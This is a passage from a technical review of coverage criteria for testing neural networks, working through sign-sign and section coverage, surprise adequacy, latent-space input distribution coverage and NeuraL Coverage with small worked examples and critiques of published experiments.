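| 4-multisection | 8 | 100% | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) |
| Strong activation | 2 | 100% | (5, 0), (0, 5) |
| Boundary | 4 | 50% | (5, 0), (0, 5) |
| Sign-sign | 2 | 50% | (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| Value-sign | 2 | 0% | None |
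| Sign-value | 2 | 50% | (1, 1), (3, 0) |
| Value-value | 2 | 100% | (1, 0), (5, 0), (0, 1), (0, 5) |

Value-sign coverage is impossible here because the signs of h1 and h2 determine the sign of y. None of the nine criteria distinguishes (8, 5) from (3, 0).

### Generating tests by linear programming

Finding two inputs that flip one chosen neuron and leave its neighbours' signs alone is hard to do by chance. Sun and colleagues instead use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values of several quantities when every constraint on them is linear. A ReLU network as a whole is not linear, but it becomes linear once the sign of every neuron is fixed, because each neuron then either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. For sign-sign coverage, the procedure is as follows:

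1. Take a correctly labelled image and record the sign of every neuron.
2. Turn each recorded sign into a constraint. For a positive neuron, the sum must be at least zero and the output must equal the sum. For a negative neuron, the sum must be below zero and the output must be zero.
3. Reverse the constraints for the condition neuron and the decision neuron.
4. Ask the solver for the input that satisfies all the constraints and is closest to the original image, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

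If no such input exists, the program tries another image. On the small network, the program might start from (1, 0) and try to meet the obligation for h1. Reversing h1 requires x1 − x2 to be negative, and keeping h2 unchanged requires x2 − x1 to be negative. These conditions can't both be true, so the solver finds no input. It does find one if the program starts from (1, 1), where x1 and x2 are tied.

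A failed attempt does not prove that an obligation is infeasible, because the constraints also fix the signs in all earlier layers, which the criterion doesn't require. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a longer version of the work, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe this as a compromise for efficiency. Each call they timed took less than a second on a laptop. For very large networks, or activation functions that do not become linear in this way, they use a search that follows the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. That search can also miss a pair that exists.

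The main experiment used ten networks that classify handwritten digits, each at least 97% accurate. The table shows the lowest and highest results among them.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Share of test pairs that were adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

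The three networks with sign-sign coverage below 90% all have five hidden layers, and Sun and colleagues observed that pairs in deeper layers can be harder to cover. On a network for small colour photographs, the gradient search achieved more than 90% sign-sign coverage, and an average of 84% of the tests were adversarial examples. On VGG16, a much larger network, they sampled 2,000 obligations that used groups of neurons as conditions. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on group size.

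Sun and colleagues take the adversarial examples as a sign that the criteria are useful, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the criterion from that of the search. The solver looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a neuron flip, and such a search might find adversarial examples whichever neurons it targeted. The longer version also reports a test of 100,000 random inputs around one image for each of ten networks, which produced adversarial examples for only one network. This suggests that the solver finds adversarial examples better than random sampling does, but it doesn't help to choose between criteria.

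One experiment does compare criteria on the same tests. Sun and colleagues started with test images of the digit 0, then added the 1s, the 2s and so on, measuring coverage at each step. With the 0s alone, neuron coverage and section coverage with two sections per neuron both passed 90% on all ten networks, so neither could rise much as the other nine digits were added. Pei and colleagues had reported lower neuron coverage on digit images, but they used a much stricter threshold, whereas Sun and colleagues only required a neuron to have a positive sign. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily as digits were added, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it measures how many tests are meaningfully different.

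The comparison is evidence against neuron coverage at a low threshold. It is weaker evidence for sign-sign coverage, because each new digit also added about 1,000 images, so the number of possible test pairs grew about a hundredfold from the first step to the last. The experiment had no control in which the suite grew without becoming more varied.

### Which network criteria subsume which

Some rankings follow directly from the definitions. Boundary coverage subsumes strong-activation coverage when both use the same upper bounds, because it includes all the same obligations and adds others. Most of the other rankings need conditions:

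| Stricter criterion | Weaker criterion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activation | Neuron | No threshold is above the neuron's training maximum |
| *k*-multisection | Neuron | Each threshold lies below the neuron's top section |
| Sign-sign | Neuron | The threshold is zero, a sum of zero counts as active, and no obligations are dropped as infeasible |
| Sign-value, value-value | *k*-multisection, strong activation | The tester chooses value functions for the purpose |

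In the small network, the top section of h1 runs from 3 to 4. Any output in this section exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so section coverage subsumes neuron coverage. With a threshold of 3.5, section coverage would not subsume neuron coverage, since an output of 3.2 reaches the top section without counting as active. The same is true with a threshold of 0.5 if some neuron never exceeded 0.3 in training.

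In the longer version, Sun and colleagues prove this ranking for neurons that were not always zero in training, using the sign instead of a threshold. Reaching the top section is enough to show that a neuron is switched on, if there are at least two sections. Their proof says that reaching any section is enough, which is not quite right because a switched-off neuron outputs zero, and zero may fall in its bottom section.

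For other pairs of criteria, satisfying one does not guarantee satisfying the other. The six tests that reach every section never exceed the training maximum, and the two that satisfy strong-activation coverage reach only the bottom sections. Top-*k* coverage and neuron coverage are also incomparable. With the tests (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), each hidden neuron has the highest output in its layer on one test, but neither reaches 0.5. Conversely, a neuron whose output is always half of another's in the same layer could be active on many tests without ever having the highest output.

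Sign-sign coverage subsumes neuron coverage when the activation threshold is zero, because a neuron that changes sign must be positive in one of the two tests. At a threshold of 0.5, however, a change from −0.1 to 0.1 meets a sign-sign obligation without covering the neuron.

Infeasible obligations cause the same problem here as for data-flow criteria. If testers drop the obligation for h2 because no suite can meet it, the tests (1, 1) and (0, 1) give full sign-sign coverage, yet the output of h1 never rises above zero. Sun and colleagues avoid this result by counting a neuron as covered when its sign is +1. But under that definition, the single test (1, 1) gives the small network 100% neuron coverage even though both hidden neurons are at zero.

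The rankings for sign-value and value-value coverage depend on what Sun and colleagues call a "suitable function". For example, sign-value coverage subsumes strong-activation coverage if the tester defines a value change as an output above the training maximum, because that definition includes the weaker criterion's requirement. In the proof for section coverage, the function describes one section, so reaching all *k* sections takes *k* different functions. The main experiment used a different kind of function, which required the decision neuron's sum to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. A sum can double from 0.1 to 0.2 and remain far below the neuron's training maximum, so doubling does not guarantee strong-activation coverage.

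Neither version of the work includes a proof that ranks the four MC/DC-style criteria against one another. The published version does not call them incomparable either, but a network with one hidden neuron is enough to show that they are. Let h = ReLU(x) and y = h − 1, and let a value change be at least a doubling. There is one obligation under each criterion, and four pairs of tests each satisfy a different one:

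| Tests (values of x) | Sum inside h | y | Criterion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | −1 → 2 | −1 → 1 | Sign-sign |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 → 2 | −0.5 → 1 | Value-sign |
| 0.5 and −1 | 0.5 → −1 | −0.5 → −1 | Sign-value |
| 2 and 6 | 2 → 6 | 1 → 5 | Value-value |

Each suite has 100% coverage under the criterion in its row and 0% under the other three, so no criterion in the family can be the strictest.

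### Paths and combinations

Sun and colleagues rank safety coverage above all of these criteria. It requires a test for every pattern of signs that the hidden neurons can take. They compare it to path coverage and prove that it subsumes sign-sign coverage, arguing that a suite with every pattern must include the two patterns that any sign-sign obligation needs.

The network with one hidden neuron shows a gap in this argument. Its two patterns are h positive and h negative, and the tests −1 and 0.5 cover both. But y is −1 on one test and −0.5 on the other, so its sign doesn't change and the sign-sign obligation is unmet. This happens because the patterns include only hidden neurons, while Sun and colleagues also count output neurons as decisions. The ranking holds if only hidden neurons count as decisions and infeasible obligations are left out.

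Safety coverage is in any case far out of reach for real networks. The first of the ten digit networks in the main experiment has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which is tiny by present standards. Its hidden layers alone give these totals:

| What tests must exercise | Number |
|---|---|
| Every neuron | 152 |
| Every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers | 2,860 |
| Every combination of on and off for two neurons in the same layer | 17,580 |
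| Every chain of one neuron per layer | 92,862 |
| Every pattern of signs | up to 2¹⁵², or about 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ |

Criteria can also fall between pairs and full patterns. DeepPath extends the idea from pairs to paths through several layers. Combinatorial testing would require every on-off combination of any two or three neurons in a layer. It would at least require the combination for the red-nosed clown, provided the "nose" and "red" neurons are in the same layer. Some combinations are infeasible, though, because neurons such as h1 and h2 in the small network can never both be positive.

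Sun and colleagues also reduce the number of obligations by keeping, for each decision neuron, only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights, which they assume have the most influence. On the ten digit-recognition networks, coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed within a few percentage points of the results under the full criterion.

### From trivial to unattainable

Usman and colleagues measured many of these criteria on the standard test sets for several networks. The table shows four of the networks. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 read digits, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. For the MC/DC family, they used groups of neurons instead of single neurons in large networks.

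| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, threshold 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| 10-multisection | 95.0% | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| 1,000-multisection | 60.2% | 59.1% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Strong activation | 0.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Boundary | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
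| Value-sign | 23.1% | 13.7% | 52.2% | 41.7% |
| Sign-value | 63.5% | 8.4% | 51.6% | 28.7% |
| Value-value | 100% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

A single criterion can sit at either end of the scale. Neuron coverage on ResNet20 falls from 100% to 14% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75, and ResNet20 goes from the best-covered network in the table to the worst. The order of the criteria also varies between networks. Sign-value coverage is eleven times as high as sign-sign coverage on LeNet-1 and slightly lower on LeNet-5. (The table leaves out top-*k* coverage, because the published figures fall steeply as *k* rises, which the definition does not allow.)

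Usman and colleagues point out that the low boundary scores are to be expected when test images resemble the training images. But the task alone doesn't determine the scores. Ma and colleagues used the same 10,000 digit images on their own LeNet-1 and measured boundary coverage of 43.3%, about fifty times as high. Networks of the same design can have different weights after training, and testing tools can differ in what they count as a neuron, so a percentage from one study is a poor target for another.

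Weyuker's complaint about unreachable branches applies even more strongly to these figures. In a program, a tester can read the uncovered code and often see whether any input could reach it. With boundary coverage at 0.9%, the other 99.1% might be outputs that unusual, untried inputs would produce or outputs that the network can never produce, and the tester has no code to read to find out which.

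## Criteria that compare test inputs with the training data

Section coverage and boundary coverage use the training data only to find each neuron's lowest and highest output. An output just above the training maximum counts the same as one far above it. Other criteria measure how a whole test input relates to the training data.

### Training data as a specification

Testers of ordinary software can derive tests from the specification. If a bus company's specification says that children pay half fare, at least one test should include a child. A network that recognises cats has no such specification, because nobody can write rules for what a cat looks like. The nearest equivalent is its training data, the thousands of labelled photographs that developers supply. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, argue that training data implicitly define a set of features, such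 as the size, position and orientation of a vehicle, and that these features can stand in for the missing specification.

Training data are an imperfect substitute for a specification. A rule such as "children pay half" applies to every child, whereas training data are only examples, so someone has to decide how far an input can be from them and still be a fair test. Surprise coverage and input distribution coverage treat this distance quite differently.

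### How surprising an input is

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, propose that a test suite should range from inputs much like the training data to inputs very unlike them. They judge similarity by how the network reacts to each input. For each training input, they record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons, often one layer, as a list of numbers called the activation trace. The surprise of a new test input is how much its trace differs from the stored ones.

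In the small network with two hidden neurons, the trace is simply (h1, h2). Suppose it was trained on four inputs:

| Training input | Activation trace | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | A |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | A |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | B |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | B |

Distance-based surprise is a ratio of two distances:

surprise = *a* ÷ *b*

Here *a* is the distance from the test's trace to the nearest training trace of the same class, and *b* is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. "Class" means the class the network predicts, so the calculation needs no correct label for the test.

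The test input (6, 0) has the trace (6, 0), and the network classifies it as A. The nearest class A trace is (4, 0), at a distance of *a* = 2. The class B trace nearest to (4, 0) is (0, 3), at a distance of *b* = √(4² + 3²) = 5. The surprise is therefore 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo want high values for inputs close to the boundary between two classes, which they consider the most valuable tests. The formula doesn't always give these inputs high values. The small network's boundary is where x1 equals x2, and the test (0.1, 0) is almost on it, but its surprise is 0.9 ÷ 3.16 = 0.28. The test (6, 0) has a higher surprise, although it is further from the boundary than any of the training inputs. A trace can move away from the training data in any direction, and the formula doesn't distinguish between directions.

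Likelihood-based surprise measures how densely the training traces are packed around the test's trace. A method called kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped bump on each training trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new trace:

density(x) = (1/*n*) × Σ K(trace(x) − trace(tᵢ))

surprise(x) = −log density(x)

K is the bump, and the sum runs over the *n* training inputs tᵢ. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. This version also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, where the distance-based version fails because there is no second class. It works poorly with many neurons. Kim, Feldt and Yoo could not compute it over a whole network, so they used single layers and dropped neurons whose output hardly varied.

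A later variant uses the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point is from the centre of a cloud of points:

surprise = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

Here *a* is the test's trace, μ is the mean of the training traces and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together. For a single neuron, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the mean. If a neuron averages 10, an output of 16 has a surprise of 3 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 1 when it is 6. Once μ and S are known, this version takes little compute because it doesn't compare tests with individual training inputs. But when the training traces form several clusters, the mean summarizes them poorly, and a trace in the empty space between clusters could score close to zero.

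### From surprise to coverage

An input can be arbitrarily surprising, so surprise has no natural maximum. To get a coverage score, the tester picks an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into *n* equal buckets:

surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test ÷ *n*

Tests above U count for nothing. Kim, Feldt and Yoo justify this by saying that an extremely surprising input may just be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. (A test that exactly repeats a training trace has a distance-based surprise of 0 and doesn't count either, because the lowest bucket excludes zero.)

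The buckets are a fixed, finite list of obligations, so the score is monotonic, order-independent and bounded. A test can cover many branches but only one bucket, so a high score can take many tests. With 1,000 buckets, 100 tests cannot score above 10%.

Surprise coverage also doesn't measure what kind of input falls in each bucket. On the small network, let U be 1 and *n* be 4. The tests (5.25, 0), (6.5, 0), (7.75, 0) and (9, 0) have distance-based surprises of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gives 100% coverage. All four belong to class A, and h2 is zero for each, so neuron coverage is only 50%. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach full neuron coverage but cover only one of the four buckets. Surprise coverage and neuron coverage are therefore incomparable. A tester could require every bucket to be covered separately for each class, but with ten classes that makes ten times as many obligations.

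### Choosing the layer, the bound and the buckets

Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose these settings by hand and always used 1,000 buckets. For likelihood-based surprise, the upper bound was 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and 150 and 5 for two networks that steer cars. For distance-based surprise, the bound was 2, and the standard digit test images reached 46% of the buckets. Raising the bound to 4 with buckets of the same width would have reduced this to 23%, assuming no image scored above 2.

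The choice of layer matters at least as much. One experiment tested how well surprise separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, on a scale where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing. These are results for the colour photographs under two methods of making adversarial examples, one that alters the image in a single step and one that takes many small steps:

| Type of surprise | Attack | An early layer | The deepest layer |
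|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Single-step | 93.3% | 59.3% |
| Likelihood | Iterative | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Distance | Single-step | 80.2% | 70.4% |
| Distance | Iterative | 70.9% | 90.5% |

Which of the two layers works better depends on the attack. On the digit classifier, one combination of attack and layer scored 38%, which means the adversarial images tended to look *less* surprising than the ordinary ones.

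Results also vary with chance in training. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained one design of digit classifier 100 times. Likelihood-based surprise scored between 88% and 96% at separating adversarial from ordinary images, depending on the run, while scores for the distance-based version stayed within about two percentage points. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging the likelihood-based results over several trained networks, which is sensible for a researcher, but a developer usually has one particular network to test.

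The distance-based version compares each test with the whole training set, and the original program took almost five minutes on a laptop to process 10,000 digit images. A faster program took 13 seconds. Using only a third of the training data also reduced the computation, and it made detection of adversarial images less than 1% worse.

Surprise does measure something relevant to errors, despite its many settings. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that images with higher surprise were harder to classify correctly. They also retrained networks on samples of 100 adversarial or synthetic images, drawn from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lowest half, the lowest three quarters or all of it. The full range gave the best results in 13 of 23 set-ups, compared with about six expected by chance. The samples were all the same size, so size cannot explain the difference.

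### Covering combinations of features

Input distribution coverage uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, and never runs the network under test. The autoencoder learns from the same training inputs, without their labels. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. It is trained to rebuild images accurately while keeping the distribution of each number close to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The set of possible lists is called the latent space, and it has one dimension per number.

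Dola and colleagues illustrate this with dSprites, a collection of black-and-white images of simple shapes. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five numbers were enough to represent it. They roughly matched horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. With real photographs, the numbers often don't match anything a person could name, and the method doesn't require them to.

It measures a test suite as follows:

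1. Discard inputs that do not resemble the training data. The main filter trains the encoder a little further on the one input and checks how much the fit improves. A large improvement suggests an unfamiliar input.
2. Encode the remaining inputs, and ignore dimensions that hardly vary from one input to another.
3. Discard any input outside the region of latent space that holds a chosen share of the probability, such as 99.99%.
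4. Divide each dimension into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the borders are at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. Count the combinations of *t* intervals, each from a different dimension, that occur in at least one test, and divide by the number of possible combinations.

With *k* dimensions and *p* intervals in each, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *p*ᵗ combinations to cover, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* dimensions. Five dimensions with four intervals each give 20 combinations for *t* = 1, 160 for *t* = 2 and 640 for *t* = 3. If the encoder had one dimension for noses and another for redness, the clown with the red nose would be a two-way combination.

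In an example by Dola and colleagues, a test suite has four dSprites images. The filter removes one that is entirely black. The other three reach 11 of the 20 single intervals, so one-way coverage is 55%. Adding two images decoded from suitable points in latent space raises coverage to 100%.

Byun and Rayadurgam introduced the idea of measuring coverage in latent space. Their criterion, manifold combination coverage, is named after the "manifold", the thin surface within the space of all possible images where realistic ones are thought to lie. It requires tests to cover combinations across all the dimensions at once. Dola and colleagues calculate that this can mean covering around 10⁸¹ combinations, so they limit *t*, the number of dimensions combined. Their main experiments use *t* = 3 and 20 intervals. Any three dimensions then have 8,000 combinations, and each test covers only one of them,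 so full coverage still takes at least 8,000 tests.

They also try to leave out infeasible obligations by counting only combinations that overlap the region from step 3. With *t* = 3 and 20 intervals, this excludes nothing, because even the three outermost intervals start well inside the region. The infeasible obligations come from encoders that do not spread images out as intended. In one model of clothing images, nine of the 20 intervals in one dimension are unreachable, so no test suite can score 100%.

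### How well it tracks features and faults

The dSprites images are useful for checking the measure because their true features are known. Dola and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging a suite: adding images with a new feature value, or adding many more images that only repeat the old values. For example, a suite with two sizes of shape had three-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it to 63.2%. Adding the new feature value increased coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was the exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

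This control, which was missing when Sun and colleagues added digits one class at a time, is good evidence that the score reflects variety and not just size. Similar evidence comes from another experiment, in which digits that all tilt to the left reached 36.3% coverage, compared with 59.3% for the full test set. A mutation score for networks, however, was 100% on both sets.

The evidence that coverage helps to find faults is much weaker. For each latent dimension, Dola and colleagues started with the test images in one interval and added those in the other intervals one interval at a time. Coverage and the number of misclassified images rose together, with rank correlations of 0.99 to 1. But each suite contains the previous one, so neither number can fall, and adding test images in random order would also produce a correlation close to 1. The experiment shows that errors are spread across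 the latent space, but to show that coverage helps to find them, the study would need to compare suites of equal size.

The choice of models affects the result, as the choice of layer does for surprise. For the colour photographs, four different autoencoders had 11, 11, 25 and 63 useful dimensions, and they gave the same random suites different scores. Three filters also gave different results, accepting 1,686, 1,845 and 1,628 of 2,000 generated images. The main filter took more than 99% of the running time, about three hours for 10,000 colour images, and a faster one cut the total to 15 minutes.

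Testers can also use the decoder to target missing combinations. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) use it to generate varied and rare tests. Dola's *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* reports that the generated suites reach 100% coverage, though a person may still have to label the images.

### Criteria defined on the output

Guo and colleagues distinguish coverage of a model's internal states, its inputs and its outputs. The simplest output criterion requires at least one test for every class the network can return. The four class A tests that gave the small network full surprise coverage would fail this criterion, but ten images, one for each digit the network can return, are enough to satisfy it for a digit classifier.

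A stricter version requires, for each pair of classes, an input on which the two classes have almost equal outputs. Such inputs are close to a decision boundary, where a small change alters the answer. Ten classes make 45 pairs and 1,000 classes make 499,500, and for many of those there may be no sensible photograph that meets the requirement. For networks that output numbers, co-domain coverage divides the range of possible outputs into intervals. It would show, for example, that a steering network had only been tested on straight roads.

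Output criteria take little computation and are easy to understand, but they don't measure how the network reached its answer. For example, images of a white cat on a sofa and a black cat in the snow meet the same obligation.

### What each kind of criterion misses

Input distribution coverage gives a suite the same score for every network trained on the same data, including a badly trained one. Developers can therefore build one varied suite and reuse it when they replace the network. But the score doesn't indicate where a particular network is fragile. Structural criteria and surprise can give different values for two networks on the same inputs, so they can detect such a weakness if it shows in the activations.

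The two approaches also treat unusual inputs differently. Kim, Feldt and Yoo want a suite to include some very surprising inputs, even adversarial examples, up to the bound. *Input Distribution Coverage* does not count any input that its filter rejects. *TEASMA* (2023), a method for assessing test suites, treats this as an advantage over structural criteria, whose scores can rise on inputs the network was never meant to handle. This matters in practice because none of the test generators reviewed in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) checked whether its inputs followed the training distribution.

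But a filter that learns from training data cannot tell a meaningless image from an ordinary one that the developers forgot to collect. If no training photograph shows a road in snow, the network could not learn about snow, and the filter may well reject the snowy tests that would reveal this. Surprise coverage would keep those tests only if their surprise stayed below the bound and they changed the activations. (The input (8, 5), which the small network gets wrong, has a surprise of just 0.2 because it produces the same activations as (3, 0).) Both measures take their obligations from the training data, so they can miss what the data lacks, just as code coverage missed the absent pensioners' fare. Finding such a gap takes information from elsewhere, such as a written list of the conditions in which the car must drive.

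## NeuraL Coverage, the criterion designed to meet eight requirements

Most network criteria depend on settings that the tester picks. Neuron coverage needs a threshold, section coverage needs a number of sections, and surprise coverage needs a layer, an upper bound and a number of buckets. NeuraL Coverage (NLC) needs none of these. Yuan and colleagues introduced it in 2023 at the International Conference on Software Engineering, together with eight requirements for a coverage criterion for neural networks. By their analysis, NLC is the only criterion that meets all eight, which makes it the most explicit candidate for a best criterion. At the same conference in 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that it does not qualify as a coverage criterion at all. (Two of these critics, Kim and Yoo, had earlier devised surprise coverage, a rival.)

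### The eight requirements

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses by hand, such as the threshold in neuron coverage.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe a neuron's continuous output precisely | A threshold of 0.5 treats outputs of 0.51 and 5 alike |
| 2. Preferably, measure correlations between neurons | Neurons in a layer process the same input together |
| 3. Analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed | Each layer refines the features found by the one before |
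| 4. Consider the density of the outputs | Common behaviour forms dense clusters, and rare behaviour lies outside them |
| 5. Allow the use of knowledge from the training data | The training data shaped the network's behaviour |
| 6. Allow calculation with matrices | Graphics processors do this very fast |
| 7. Allow efficient updates as tests arrive | Test generators produce inputs a few at a time |
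| 8. Preferably, have no hyperparameters | Different settings give different scores |

Neuron coverage fails the first requirement because it uses a threshold, and section coverage fails it because it treats all outputs within a section as equal. Both also measure neurons one by one, which conflicts with the second requirement. The eight requirements reasonably describe what a good measurement of a network's activity might look like, but none of them requires that adding tests never lower the score or that the score have a maximum.

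### From variance to a score

For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output over the test suite:

variance = average of (output − mean output)²

If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the mean is 0, both squared differences are 100, and so the variance is 100. For two neurons, the corresponding quantity is the covariance:

covariance = average of (output 1 − mean 1) × (output 2 − mean 2)

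It is positive if the two neurons tend to be high on the same tests, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A layer with *m* neurons has an *m* × *m* covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. NLC averages the absolute values of all the entries and then adds up the layers:

layer score = (1/*m*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of neurons *i* and *j*|

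NLC = sum of the layer scores

In the small network with two hidden neurons, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) give each hidden neuron the outputs 1 and 0. Both variances are 0.25. The covariance is −0.25, because one neuron is on when the other is off. All four entries of the covariance matrix have an absolute value of 0.25, so the hidden layer scores 0.25. The output *y* is 1 on one test and −1 on the other, so the output layer scores 1. NLC is the sum of the two layer scores, 1.25.

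The calculation involves no threshold, sections or choice of layer. A program that stores the number of tests, the means and the matrices can add a new test without going back to the old ones. A tester can also start from matrices computed on the training data. The main drawback is memory use, since a layer with 1,000 neurons needs a matrix with a million entries.

### Ranking test suites in advance

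Yuan and colleagues tested NLC as a measure of test suite quality and as a guide for programs that generate tests by altering existing images. They reported that it outperformed earlier criteria. Kim and colleagues consider the test-generation study properly designed but object to how Yuan and colleagues compared test suites.

Researchers have no comprehensive collection of real neural network faults on which to compare criteria. Yuan and colleagues therefore decided in advance how several test suites should rank and checked which criteria reproduced that order. One ranking, based on diversity, put a suite of 10,000 ordinary test images first. The second-ranked suite had 100,000 images made by adding random noise to only 100 of the originals, and the third had 10,000 images made in the same way.

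Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the criteria gave higher scores to inputs that reveal faults. They expected adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary test images, and many existing criteria ranked them this way. They also altered 1,000 test images with the methods that produce adversarial examples, but without changing the network's answers. The 10,000 ordinary images were expected to score higher than these altered ones, but only NLC ranked them that way. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria were responding to the alterations and not to errors.

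This is a fair argument against the other criteria if the altered images are poor tests, but Kim and colleagues dispute that they are. The alterations move an image closer to the boundary between two classes, where further training could easily change the network's answer, so such images may be useful for checking later versions of the network. Kim and colleagues also object to the assumption that a suite that reveals more faults should have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a fault usually covers much less than a large suite in which every test passes.

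To support this, Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of an image classifier with a tool that introduces mistakes developers typically make. They then altered the test images without changing the network's answers. The original images killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46.

The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better. At best, they killed the same 44 mutants as the ordinary images and two more. If each of those two was equally likely to be killed by either set alone, the altered images would have killed both by chance one time in four. If the two sets killed different mutants, the evidence is weaker still. A rough tie does count against the assumption that altered images are poor tests. However, Kim and colleagues describe altering the original test set, not a sample of 1,000 images from it, so the experiment appears to compare sets of similar size. Yuan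 and colleagues, by contrast, had ranked the ordinary images higher partly because there were ten times as many of them.

### What counts as diverse

Kim and colleagues argue that the diversity ranking depends on how one measures difference. A tester can compare pixels, positions in an autoencoder's latent space, or the outputs of the network's neurons. The ranking seems more obvious because 100 photographs with different noise look like 100 photographs, but two images that look the same to a person can produce very different neuron outputs, as adversarial examples do.

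They tested the ranking by comparing histograms of neuron activations for the full test set with histograms for sets of noisy copies, averaged over 20 training runs. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two histograms are identical. The table shows each noisy set's divergence from the full test set.

| How the 100 original images were chosen | Divergence from the full test set |
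|---|---|
| At random | 0.0000587 |
| One from each of 100 clusters | 0.0000795 |
| All from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

Copying 100 randomly chosen images, as Yuan and colleagues did, therefore produced a set almost indistinguishable from the full set on this measure. Copying similar images produced a set about 190 times as far from the full set.

But a histogram that matches the average does not show that a set is equally varied. A random sample of 100 people can have nearly the same average income and age profile as a city but miss most of its occupations. In a second check, Kim and colleagues grouped the test images into 40 clusters and found that 40 images, one per cluster, covered every cluster. This result follows from how they chose the images, and a finer grouping would have required more images.

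The experiments show that "more diverse" has no single meaning for these suites, so a criterion that fails to reproduce the ranking is not necessarily wrong. The dSprites experiment by Dola and colleagues had a more reliable basis for judging diversity because it used images with known features.

### When a useful test lowers the score

Kim and colleagues' more basic objection is that, under the formula, adding tests can lower the variance. The neuron whose outputs were 10 and −10 had a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one and might also find a fault at 5.

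Typical tests have this effect. If *n* tests have a mean output of μ and a standard deviation of σ (the square root of the variance), a new test with output *x* lowers the variance whenever

|*x* − μ| < σ × √((*n* + 1)/*n*)

For a large suite, this means any output within about one standard deviation of the mean. If the outputs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of new tests fall in that band. For a small suite, the band can extend beyond every output seen so far. For example, if the first two outputs are 10 and −10, a third output of 12 lowers the variance from 100 to 98.7.

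The covariances can make matters worse. Suppose a layer has one neuron that responds to noses and one that responds to red, and each outputs either 0 or 4. An ordinary face gives (4, 0) and a red car gives (0, 4). The variances are 4, the covariance is −4, and the layer scores 4. Adding the clown with the red nose, which gives (4, 4), lowers both variances to 3.56 and shrinks the covariance to −1.78, so the score drops to 2.67. The argument for neuron coverage was meant to encourage tests like the clown, yet including it lowers the NLC score. NLC takes absolute values, so two neurons that always move in opposite directions count as much as two that always move together, and a test that breaks the pattern reduces the covariance's magnitude.

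In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models by adding adversarial texts to suites of correctly classified ones. NLC fell in all 13 combinations of model, task type and attack. They also give the condition under which variance falls, although they print the fraction under the square root upside down.

### Updating only when the score rises

Yuan and colleagues knew that NLC could fall, and proposed updating it only with tests that increase it. The score then never falls during testing, but it depends on the order of the tests.

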